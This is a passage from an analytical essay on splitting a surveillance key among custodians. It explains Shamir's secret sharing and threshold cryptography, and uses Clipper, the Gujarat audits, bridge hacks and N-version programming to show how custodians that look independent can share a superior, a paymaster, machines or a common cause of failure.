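# Independence, jurisdiction and collusion among the custodians of a shared key

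## How a key is split among custodians, and what the mathematics assumes

Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique dating from 1979, divides a secret, usually a key, among several custodians so that a fixed number of them can use it together while any smaller number learn nothing about it. Each custodian's piece is called a key share, and a threshold of t of n means that any t of the n custodians can use the key. Commercial products now protect cryptocurrency wallets with descendants of the technique, as Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues noted in *Thetacrypt* (2025). Cryptographers have also repeatedly proposed using secret sharing to restrain governments, by splitting the key to a surveillance power among several bodies so that no single one can activate it.

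In one example, a government already runs a monitoring system and may widen it only if three of five custodians agree. The custodians are a nominee of the governing party, a nominee of the opposition, a judge, a civil-society body and a foreign state. The requester, such as the interior ministry, sends all five the same file, which states what it wants to add to the system, on what legal ground and for how long. Each custodian reads the file and decides independently. It agrees by running a short computation with its key share and sending back the result, and refuses by doing nothing. The change goes through once three results are in, even if the other two custodians never respond.

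A custodian knows what is in the file and what it can find out for itself. The cryptography does not help it judge whether the ministry's reasons are true.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. If the rule is three of five custodians, they need ten locks, one for each pair. Only the three people outside a pair get keys to its lock, so each custodian carries six keys. The numbers of locks and keys rise steeply as the group grows.

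Shamir replaced the locks with school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1. His scheme makes the secret the height of a curve at x = 0 and gives each custodian the height at a different x.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. The dealer does all the arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three key shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3: 10, 2 (the remainder of 13) and 5 (the remainder of 16).

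Suppose custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares. The line drops by 8 in one step, from 10 to 2, and −8 is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 10 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. This pair can also double share 1 and subtract share 2, which gives 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. For custodians 1 and 3, the line drops by 5 over two steps. Since −5 is 6 modulo 11, the slope is half of 6, which is again 3, and they recover the same secret.

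Custodian 1 cannot work out the secret from its share of 10 alone. The secret could be 0 if the slope is 10, or 1 if the slope is 9, and every candidate from 0 to 10 goes with exactly one slope. Because the dealer drew the slope uniformly at random, all eleven candidates stay equally likely. The dealer has to allow a slope of 0, because excluding it would reveal to custodian 1 that the secret is not 10. No amount of computing power changes this, because the share contains no information about the secret.

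To require three of five shares, the dealer uses a parabola with two random coefficients and hands out five points on it. Any three points determine the curve, while any two leave every secret possible. Real keys need a far larger prime than 11, but the method is the same. The dealer can also choose a new curve through the same secret and reissue all the shares, which Shamir recommended doing often. A thief who stole one share before the reissue and another after it would hold points on different curves, which can't be combined.

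### Using the key without assembling it

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Executives carry cards with key shares, and a machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The whole key therefore exists briefly in one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and use it without the executives from then on. In the monitoring example, a single legitimate approval could leave the ministry with a permanent copy of the key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

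Threshold cryptography lets the custodians jointly compute what a single key-holder would have computed, "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

The toy shares from above show how. In many encryption systems, decrypting a message requires raising some number from the ciphertext to the power of the secret key. Suppose that number is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps. The group needs 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Custodian 1 computes 2¹⁰, which leaves 12, and sends the 12. Custodian 2 sends 2² = 4. Squaring custodian 1's number and dividing by custodian 2's applies the doubling-and-subtracting shortcut to the exponents. The result is 144 / 4 = 36, which leaves 13, so the group can decrypt the message without anyone reconstructing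 the key, 7.

With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 12 to the exponent 10 and learn a share. With the much larger numbers used in practice, security depends on that step being too hard to compute. Threshold decryption therefore relies on an assumption about computational difficulty that Shamir's scheme alone does not need.

*Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of decryption into a system that lets financial regulators jointly open encrypted records of transfers between blockchains. The system needs no dealer. Each regulator draws its own random polynomial and sends every other regulator one point on it, and each then adds up the points it holds. The sums are shares of a key that no one has ever seen. Barbaraci and colleagues rate this as safer than a trusted dealer, though arguably more complex. For the five custodians,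 the added complexity seems clearly worth it, because a ministry that generated the key and handed out the shares could have kept a copy.

Threshold signing similarly lets any large enough group of custodians, but no smaller one, produce a valid digital signature. It probably suits the running example better than decryption does. The monitoring software stores a public key and installs a change only if the order carries a signature that matches the key. Since the signature covers the exact text of the order, the ministry cannot collect three approvals for one district and apply them to the whole country. All of this assumes that the software actually rejects unsigned orders.

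The underlying cryptography is maturing, but standards are still some way off. By October 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, had received 60 preview proposals for threshold signing, threshold decryption and related tools, but had not confirmed deadlines for the full submissions.

### Three to misuse, three to block

The theorems behind these schemes guarantee two things. Fewer than t shares reveal nothing about the key (or, for threshold decryption and signing, nothing that a realistic attacker could compute), and any t shares are enough to use it. The second guarantee normally appears as a reassurance that the system will work when people need it, but it holds whatever the custodians' purpose. If t is three, three custodians who have taken a bribe perform the same computation and get the same result as three who have read a lawful request.

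So it takes t custodians to misuse the key. If b of the n custodians refuse, n − b are left, and the key stays locked as long as n − b is smaller than t. It therefore takes at least n − t + 1 custodians to block the key.

Under a three-of-five rule, it takes three custodians to misuse the key and three to block its use. For n custodians, these two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other. Under four of five, misuse takes four custodians, but any two can block. Under five of five, misuse takes all five, but a single custodian who is stubborn, ill or bankrupt can block any use of the key. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" and warned that giving each of them a veto could paralyse the group. Li and colleagues accept that the records stay shut if n − t + 1 of their regulators are out of action, in exchange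 for stopping any one regulator from opening them alone.

A three-of-five scheme strikes the balance between loss and theft that Shamir favoured, n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of shares and t is the number needed to recover the key. If two shares burn and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key but the thief cannot.

Papers count custodians differently, which can mislead readers. Barbaraci and colleagues use t for the largest number of custodians who can go bad without harm, so t + 1 custodians are needed to act. Brandão and Peralta use separate symbols for the number of parties an attacker may corrupt and the number who must take part.

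Both numbers count shares, and they are a poor guide to how many custodians decide independently. If the governing-party nominee will approve whatever the ministry sends, the ministry needs only two of the other four custodians to meet the three-of-five rule.

### The assumption that no proof covers

Every security proof of this kind begins by limiting what the attacker can do. Li and colleagues assume, among other limits, that the adversary cannot corrupt t or more regulators at the same time. Their theorem on "collusion resistance" then shows that t − 1 corrupt regulators learn nothing. This result is correct and useful, but the proof assumes that t custodians will not collude, and that assumption has to be justified separately.

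Commercial rivalry is a common reason for assuming that custodians won't collude. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MORSE*, divide data between two servers that belong to different cloud companies. They argue that self-interest keeps each company from revealing its shares to the other, because doing so would give the other company evidence of a data leak, which it could use to invoke privacy law against the first and take over its customers. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Silent Guardians*, say only that collusion between independent providers such as AWS and Azure is "unlikely in practice".

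This argument has some force for two firms selling to the same customers, but it depends on several conditions. The firm that receives the leak must gain more by exposing it than by using it, and once it has used the data, exposure incriminates both firms. A regulator must be willing to act. There must also be no outside party, such as a government, that can demand both shares. Very little of the argument applies to a judge and an opposition nominee, who have no market share to lose.

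Another defence relies on criminal law. In the system that Li and colleagues describe, the key-holders are a financial intelligence unit, a financial supervisor, an industry body, foreign agencies and a judicial department. They argue that collusion by t of these key-holders would take coordinated action across several independent authorities and would be "a prosecutable offense in most jurisdictions", but they cite no statute. The judicial department includes the police and the prosecutors, so the people who would have to bring the case may be among the colluders. Prosecutors would also have to discover the collusion. The design calls for a public log entry at every decryption, but the regulators exchange their partial results over a private channel, and Li and colleagues explicitly assume that they follow the procedure. Regulators who have agreed to break the rules can leave out the log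 entry. The penalty therefore looks hard to enforce, though how far penalties deter collusion in general is a separate question.

Neither defence is cryptographic. The theorem and its proof would still hold if AWS and Azure were replaced by two subsidiaries of one company, if the offence were repealed, or if the supervisor and the police were put under one minister. But these changes would affect whether the theorem's premise is true, and the evidence for that lies in ownership records, statutes, budgets and the past conduct of the bodies concerned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that legal authorisation "is not a cryptographic condition".

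### Escrowed decryption

The standard application of this to surveillance is escrowed decryption, in which an authority can read an intercepted message only with the help of custodians. *Escrowed decryption protocols for lawful interception of encrypted data* (Nuñez, Agudo and Lopez, 2019) gives a clear version. When a user registers a public key, the user and a certification authority jointly produce one escrow share for each custodian. People then send that user encrypted messages as normal. To read an intercepted message, an investigating authority sends part of the ciphertext to the custodians. Those who agree apply their shares and return the results, which took about 14 milliseconds per custodian in the prototype. The authority then combines the results with its own secret key to decrypt the message.

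One variant requires every custodian to take part, and the other requires only a threshold number of them. According to the paper, a real deployment would probably have about five to eight custodians. They decide on each request on legal or technical grounds and may publish a log of the requests they receive, though the encryption cannot enforce this.

The design has strengths. It never puts the user's private key into storage, whereas the Clipper chip, the US government's escrow plan of the 1990s, stored device keys. Approval for one message does not let the authority read the next. The custodians cannot read anything even if they pool all their shares, because the last step needs the authority's key. The drawback of that privacy is that a custodian must decide without seeing the message, relying on whatever papers the authority has attached.

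The proof by Nuñez and colleagues does not cover collusion between the investigating authority and the custodians. They exclude it on the ground that it is no different from a legitimate request. They are right, and the exclusion seems unavoidable, because the lawful procedure also consists of the authority and the custodians working together to decrypt a message. They tell anyone who deploys the system to find other measures against such collusion. They also exclude collusion with the certification authority, which handles all the escrow shares at registration and could stand in for the custodians. Choosing five custodians carefully therefore gives little protection if the investigating authority can go to the certification authority instead.

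*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) puts more weight on the choice of custodians. It proposes a way for police to unlock a seized phone, with courts, government agencies, civil rights watchdogs and academic institutions checking each request. Police must also track down a randomly chosen set of other people's devices and get approvals from them, which makes mass use laborious. The security model allows individual custodians to be corrupt as long as at least one follows the protocol. This assumption is much weaker than assuming an honest majority, and easier to believe, but it helps only where the honest custodian's consent is required. If any three of five custodians can approve a request, three corrupt ones can do so without the two honest ones. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler also say that the scheme needs a country with some trusted independent institutions and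 may be infeasible under a totalitarian government.

Part of the legal check can be built into the protocol. In *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues describe a committee that holds the shared decryption key and releases a user's secret only after police prove, without disclosing the details, that they have a court-signed warrant. Each release leaves a trace on a ledger for an auditor to examine. Because attackers can corrupt custodians whose names they know, the committee's members stay anonymous until they have done their work. A judge and two party nominees can hardly stay anonymous, since much of their value lies in the public knowing who they are. The committee also holds only part of what police need, and the company running the service keeps the rest offline, so a corrupt majority on the committee would still need the company's help.

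## Separate on paper and independent in fact

If one minister can give orders to three of the five custodians, the ministry only has to persuade that minister, and it makes no difference what the other two custodians think.

Custodians are formally separate when they are distinct legal persons, offices or states. Anyone can check this in a statute book or a company register. They are effectively independent when no single actor or event can bring several of them to the same decision regardless of their own judgement. This is much harder to check, because it depends on what somebody could do to the custodians, and in most schemes nobody has tried yet.

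The definition mentions the custodians' own judgement because independent people often agree. Five custodians can all approve a well-founded request without being any less independent, so a run of unanimous votes proves little. The test is whether they would still approve a bad request that someone powerful wanted.

Independence in this sense is also different from impartiality. The opposition nominee is a partisan, which is why the scheme includes a nominee from each side. If the company that sells the monitoring system bribes only one custodian, it compromises only one share. Two custodians who answer to rival interests are both poor custodians, but they are still independent of each other. The danger comes from a common superior, an actor able to instruct, pay, dismiss or compel more than one custodian.

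One test of independence is to count the custodians each possible superior could deliver and compare the total with the threshold. Suppose the justice minister sets the budget of the judge's court, pays the civil-society body an annual grant, and leads the party that picked the governing-party nominee. If all three custodians would give way, the minister can deliver three shares and doesn't need the other two. If an endowment replaces the grant, the minister can deliver only two, and has to persuade the opposition nominee, the civil-society body or the foreign state on the merits. The same test applies to blocking, because an actor who can keep three custodians from responding can prevent the key from being used.

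In commercial products, a key can have more shares than decision-makers. Ripple, a payments company, describes four key shares in the documentation for its key-management service, and any three can sign. Ripple runs the machines that hold two of the shares, and the customer runs the machines that hold the other two. Neither can sign alone, so both have to agree, and the fourth share only lets them keep signing if one machine fails. The design is sensible, but it has two decision-makers, and a reader who saw only "three of four" might easily assume there were four.

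### The ties between custodians

The person who appoints a custodian gets to choose whose judgement the scheme will rely on. This influence is real, but it acts once, and it fades if the custodian then serves a long fixed term and can't return for another. A power to dismiss lasts as long as the custodian is in office. It also works without anyone using it, since a custodian who expects to lose the post after refusing may never refuse. (The removal of members from oversight boards comes up later, with the courts and rival parties.)

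Pay works much like dismissal but is harder to spot, because it includes grants, office space, seconded staff and the prospect of another contract. Instruction is more direct. If a superior can lawfully order a custodian to grant a request, the custodian's opinion of the request has no effect on the outcome. Whoever supplies and runs a custodian's equipment may not need to influence the custodian at all, since an administrator who can log in to the machine that holds a key share can use the share without the custodian's involvement.

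Even custodians with none of these ties may process requests without judging them. If the law obliges a custodian to act whenever it receives a correctly completed form, anyone who can complete the form controls that custodian. Two such custodians may be in different countries, have different paymasters and share no superior in the ordinary sense, but they are not effectively independent, because the requester can bring both to the same decision whatever they think of it.

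A custodian who only processes requests still offers some protection against outsiders and rogue employees, because a thief has to break into two buildings instead of one and each custodian keeps its own record of what it released. Such a custodian does little against a requester that uses the proper channels for a bad purpose.

### Clipper: two custodians under one President

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key so that it could still carry out wiretaps, and it split each key in two to make this more acceptable.

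The method was even simpler than Shamir's. It used XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits position by position and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the key is 1011. The designers give the first custodian a random string, say 0110, and the second custodian the XOR of that string and the key, which is 1101. Anyone who holds both strings can XOR them to recover 1011. Real Clipper keys had 80 bits, and recovering one required both components. In its *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994), NIST correctly told senators that knowing one component revealed nothing about the key, for the same reason that one of Shamir's shares reveals nothing.

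In February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two custodians. The Department of Justice (1994) said it chose them because they could safeguard sensitive information and respond quickly when a wiretap picked up encrypted communications. It did not list independence from each other or from the investigators among its reasons.

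The two bodies were formally separate, in different departments with different buildings and staff. But the President appoints the heads of both departments and can dismiss them. The White House had also assigned the Attorney General to arrange who would hold the keys and to review the procedures agencies used to establish their authority to receive them. The Attorney General heads the department that includes the FBI, which had an obvious use for the keys.

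The custody of the Clipper chip's "family key" suggests that the designers gave little weight to actual independence between custodians. All Clipper chips shared this key, which investigators needed to read a chip's serial number. NIST told the senators that it too came from two independently generated numbers, one held by the Department of Justice and the other by the FBI, which is part of that department.

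The Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) set the release rules. An agency that encountered a Clipper-encrypted call during a federal wiretap sent both custodians a certification. It had to name the agency and the certifying official, state that the agency had the necessary legal authorisation and when it expired, identify the source of the authorisation by docket number or similar, and give the serial numbers of the chip and the decryption device. The rule was that each custodian, on receiving the certification, "shall release the necessary key component". A government attorney would confirm the certification in writing "as soon thereafter as practicable", so the custodians could release their components before the confirmation arrived.

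The custodians did not have to check whether the certification was true or see the court order. Once they had released the key, the procedures made the Department of Justice responsible for checking that the authorisation existed. For wiretaps by state and local police, the department "may" make the same inquiry. Breaking the procedures would not give a defendant grounds to have the evidence thrown out.

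This arrangement can be fairly defended. Ordinary wiretap law required a judge to approve an interception first, so the court decided whether it was justified and the custodians guarded the keys. A detective who wanted to listen in on a former spouse would have had to lie in writing to two federal offices, and both would have kept the document. The design looks reasonably good against that sort of abuse.

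The split between custodians looks much weaker against abuse from the top. Froomkin (1996), in *It Came From Planet Clipper*, pointed out that no specific legislation backed the safeguards. The agencies had issued them as procedural rules, without the public notice and comment that US law requires for many regulations, so the government kept the right to change them at any time, perhaps without telling anyone. A President could therefore have lawfully directed the Attorney General to amend the rules in secret and have both halves of any key sent to whomever the President chose. The custodians' vaults and audit trails would have offered no protection, since the custodians would have been handing over the keys under the rules then in force.

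This argument concerns what the rules allowed and is not evidence that any President gave such an order. Clipper sold so badly that the arrangement was never tested much. The legal reasoning still seems sound, because a custodian remains independent only as long as the requester's superior chooses not to rewrite the rule that sets the custodian's duties.

The government's reply came in June 1994, when NIST told the senators that an interagency working group was "examining organizations outside the Cabinet Departments" as alternative custodians. Two years later, Froomkin still listed NIST and the Treasury office as the two holders. Outside custodians would have been an improvement, because the President would have found it harder to order a private body to release keys, and a secret change to the rules would have had to involve people with less reason to keep quiet. But under the "shall release"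 wording, they still could not have refused a properly completed form. An effective repair would have needed both to move the keys out of the Cabinet, so that the custodians no longer had a common superior, and to give the custodians the power to refuse.

### What payment does: the Gujarat audits

Few governments would try to give orders to a judge or a charity, but most pay judges and many fund charities. Some of the clearest evidence on how payment affects a supposedly independent check comes from pollution audits in western India.

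From 1996, the state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly report by an outside auditor hired and paid by the plant. On paper, the rules protected the auditors' independence. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

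Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In about half of the plants, chosen at random, they changed the auditor's position in several ways at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
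- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was probably less than it cost to take the readings properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the better half 52,500.

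Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. At these plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant to be within the legal limit. The pattern was especially blatant for airborne particles, where the auditors put 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without standing out.

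The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80% but did not end them. At the treated plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell in that convenient band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. The plants also cut their pollution, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate figures.

The most useful result for anyone choosing custodians is that the same audit firms reported differently under the two arrangements. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both at once. Comparing each firm with itself across both years, Duflo and colleagues found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treated plants. So the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Choosing custodians for their good character but letting the requester pay them is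 an approach that would probably have worked poorly in Gujarat.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so they tested the changes as one package, and the 80% can't be credited to the central pool alone. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-measurement, a plant could top up the flat fee with a bribe. Re-measurement is a weak incentive without random assignment, because a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of doing the work. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for its effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

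The comparison between auditors and custodians is also limited. An auditor reports a number that a second team can check by visiting the same chimney ten days later, but a custodian judges whether a reason is good enough, which no instrument can measure. Paying custodians according to how often they approve or refuse would be worse than paying them a flat fee. The closest equivalent to the second team's check might be a later review of whether the ministry's factual statements were true and whether the custodian had asked about them. The experiment also provides no evidence about groups, because each Gujarati auditor worked alone on a plant, whereas the five custodians act together.

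With those cautions, the suspicion of letting a body choose and pay the people who scrutinise it also applies here. If the interior ministry pays for all five custodians out of its own budget, it is in the same position with each of them as the Gujarati plant was with its auditor.

A permanent central pool needs someone to run it, and an official who can raise one custodian's fee and delay another's becomes their common superior. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and they had no stake in any plant. In a permanent scheme, the risk is smaller if the law fixes the fees in advance and leaves the official no discretion over individual payments. Gujarat's flat fee worked this way, though Duflo and colleagues adopted it for a different reason.

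### Who runs the machines

The ties described so far all influence a custodian's decisions, but whoever controls the custodian's equipment can bypass those decisions. In *MPC-based key management*, a talk at a NIST workshop, Pagter (2020) called the question of who controls each component of a split-key system "fundamental but often ignored". Two cryptocurrency failures show what happens when designers ignore it.

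Both involved a bridge, a service that locks up coins on one blockchain and issues equivalent ones on another. A bridge holds a lot of other people's money, so its operators usually require several parties to sign each withdrawal.

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Its bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, the machines that confirm transactions. Each validator had its own complete signing key rather than a share of one, but the rule works like a threshold. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, one short of the threshold. Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another.

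In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling to handle a surge in users and asked Axie DAO for help. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. The following March, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took over its four validators. They used the old permission to get the DAO's signature too, then withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit.

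An ownership chart drawn on the day of the theft would have correctly shown two organisations. The connection that mattered in the theft was a favour between colleagues during a busy month. No one had to persuade or bribe anybody at Axie DAO, and nothing in the company's account suggests that anybody there knew.

Sky Mavis at first identified the small number of validators as the root cause. It raised the threshold to eight of nine, and Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) set a target of 21 validators within three months and more than 100 in the long run. The higher threshold would have stopped these attackers, who had five signatures. But it also lets any two validators block a withdrawal, so a company that runs four can do it alone. Sky Mavis had originally picked five because some validators kept falling behind the others, a fault that causes more trouble under a high threshold. Adding validators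 helps only if different people run them, because a hundred validators on one company's servers would have given the attackers little extra work beyond copying more keys.

Multichain, another bridge, advertised a stronger safeguard. It used threshold signing, under the broader name of multi-party computation, so no single machine ever held the whole key. Fantom Foundation, a customer, later sued in the Singapore High Court and said the user agreement had promised machines "incapable of one-person control" (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, 2024). In July 2023 somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge, and Fantom argued that this was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control over the assets. Multichain did not defend the case, so Fantom won by default. The judge stressed that the facts were mainly Fantom's account and that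 he was making no finding on their merits.

Better evidence comes from Multichain's own statement, which Binance (2023) reposted in full. Chinese police took the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May 2023. His colleagues then contacted the operators of the signing machines and learned that the operators' access keys no longer worked. All the machines ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The police also had his computers, phones and hardware wallets.

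In June Zhaojun's family got into the account from a computer at his home. On 7 July funds left the bridge for unknown addresses, and the account's records showed a login from Kunming. Two days later his sister moved what was left to addresses she controlled, telling the team that she was protecting it. The police detained her too. The statement does not establish who made the transfers of 7 July. According to The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025), a New York court was still keeping $63 million of the stolen coins frozen in October 2025.

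Multichain's operators were real people with real access, and the cryptography may well have worked as designed, but they all depended on one man's account. This broke both guarantees a threshold is supposed to give. Someone with access to the account could apparently take the money without the operators, and once the man was in custody, the operators could not use or repair the machines. His arrest also gave one state's police the devices through which all the shares could be reached, wherever the operators lived.

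The five custodians in the monitoring example could end up in the same position without anyone intending it. The interior ministry has an IT department and the civil-society body probably doesn't, so the ministry might naturally issue all five with the same secure laptops and a support contract. The contractor would then have administrator rights on every machine that holds a share. Each custodian needs its own machine, its own account and a technician whom the others do not employ. That costs money, which again raises the question of who pays. Separate machines can still run the same faulty software or show their owners the same false document, a problem of shared causes that is discussed next.

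### Questions that expose the ties

Publishing the custodians' names helps, but it doesn't show that they are independent. NEAR's *Network & Security Overview* describes a signing network with a public page listing the organisations that operate its machines, but Multichain could have published an accurate list of operators too. The questions below cover what such a list leaves out. For each one, an assessor should ask to see the contract, budget line or account settings rather than accept an assurance, which Multichain's customers also had.

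- Who chose each custodian, and did the same person or party have the final say over more than one of them?
- Who can remove a custodian, decline to renew its term or abolish its office? Could they do it while a request is pending?
- How much of each custodian's income comes from the requester, or from anyone the requester controls? Who could cut it next year, and would they have to give a reason?
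- If a central fund pays the custodians, who runs the fund, and can that person treat one custodian differently from another?
- Who may lawfully give each custodian an order? Who can change the rules for using a share, and would the public find out?
- May a custodian refuse a request that is formally in order but seems wrong? Has any custodian ever done so, and what happened to it afterwards?
- Which statements in the file can a custodian check with someone other than the requester?
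- On whose machine and under whose account does each share sit? Who can reset the password, and who can lock the custodian out?
- Whom has each custodian allowed to sign or log in on its behalf, and on what date does each permission expire?
- Which names come up more than once in the answers, and how many shares could each of them deliver or withhold?

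## Shared causes that subvert several custodians at once

Suppose the ministry's file cites approval of the new cameras by an expert panel that does not exist. The opposition nominee, the civil-society body and the foreign state may all believe the file and agree. The ministry would then have its three approvals, even though no custodian had taken a bribe, followed an order or spoken to the others.

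A common cause is one event or weakness that subverts several custodians at once, without any agreement among them. Custodians who collude know they are breaking the rules, so a penalty may deter one who is thinking of selling its approval. It does not deter a custodian who believes it is doing its job. A common cause can also be easier for an attacker to exploit, because the attacker only has to compromise one thing that three custodians rely on, rather than find three custodians willing to cheat.

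A single cause can subvert several custodians at once. It may be the file they are assessing, the software that displays it, or an AI model that several of them use to assess it. It may also be a firm that controls several keys or a legal order that reaches several custodians.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often custodians like these fail, and the 10% is there only to keep the arithmetic easy.

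Suppose each of the five custodians has a 10% chance of failing, either by approving something it should have refused or by losing control of its share. If they fail independently, the chance that a particular three fail and the other two don't is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ten ways to pick the three, so the chance that exactly three fail is 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or all five fail brings the total to about 0.9%.

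If each custodian's risk stays at 10% but half of it comes from a single event that subverts all five, there is a 5% chance of losing the key to that event alone. Separate failures raise the total to about 5.1%. Misuse is then six times as likely as before, even though each custodian is just as reliable.

| Rule | All risk independent | One tenth of the risk shared | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
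| Three of five | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 1.1% | 5.0% |

Moving from three of five to five of nine cuts the independent risk to about a tenth but barely changes the last column. More custodians or a higher threshold help only against independent failures. The middle column may be more worrying, because a designer could easily overlook a shared risk of 1%, and under five of nine it makes misuse about twelve times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

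Limiting how many custodians one event can reach works better. If the 5% event subverts only two of the five, the ministry still has to get a third approval some other way, and the risk of misuse under the three-of-five rule falls to about 1.8%. If it subverts three, the risk rises back above 5%. So under this rule no more than two custodians should depend on the same software, adviser or source of facts. The same limit guards against blocking, since an outage that silences three custodians makes the key unusable.

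### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software reliable by writing it several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

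Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other but could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

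Of the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson tested, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates imply only about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Splitting the work between two universities did not help much, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both.

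Some of these faults came from ordinary gaps in knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail at a computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

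Supporters of the method, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own six-program study, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. About 1990, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, since quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its team, which included one of the critics, had also rejected independence.

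That account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to explain away. The critics may still have been right that better methods would reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson asked for controlled experiments to test this, and they never said N-version programming was useless.

A recent rerun supports both parts of their position. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of the resulting programs, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

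Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the faults found in only one program and left the shared ones, much as the table above suggests.

People who work separately, honestly and well probably still make mistakes on the same difficult cases, as the programs did, although custodians are not programs and there is no reference answer for whether a surveillance request is justified. Their reasons may differ. A judge might miss a technical trick in the file that the civil-society body spots, while both miss a change to a definition in an annex, the judge for lack of time and the civil-society body for lack of a lawyer. The experiments may understate the danger because their inputs were random, whereas a ministry chooses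 what it sends and can look for requests that all five custodians will misread.

### Bybit: several signers and one false display

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a wallet that required several employees to approve each transfer, at least three according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

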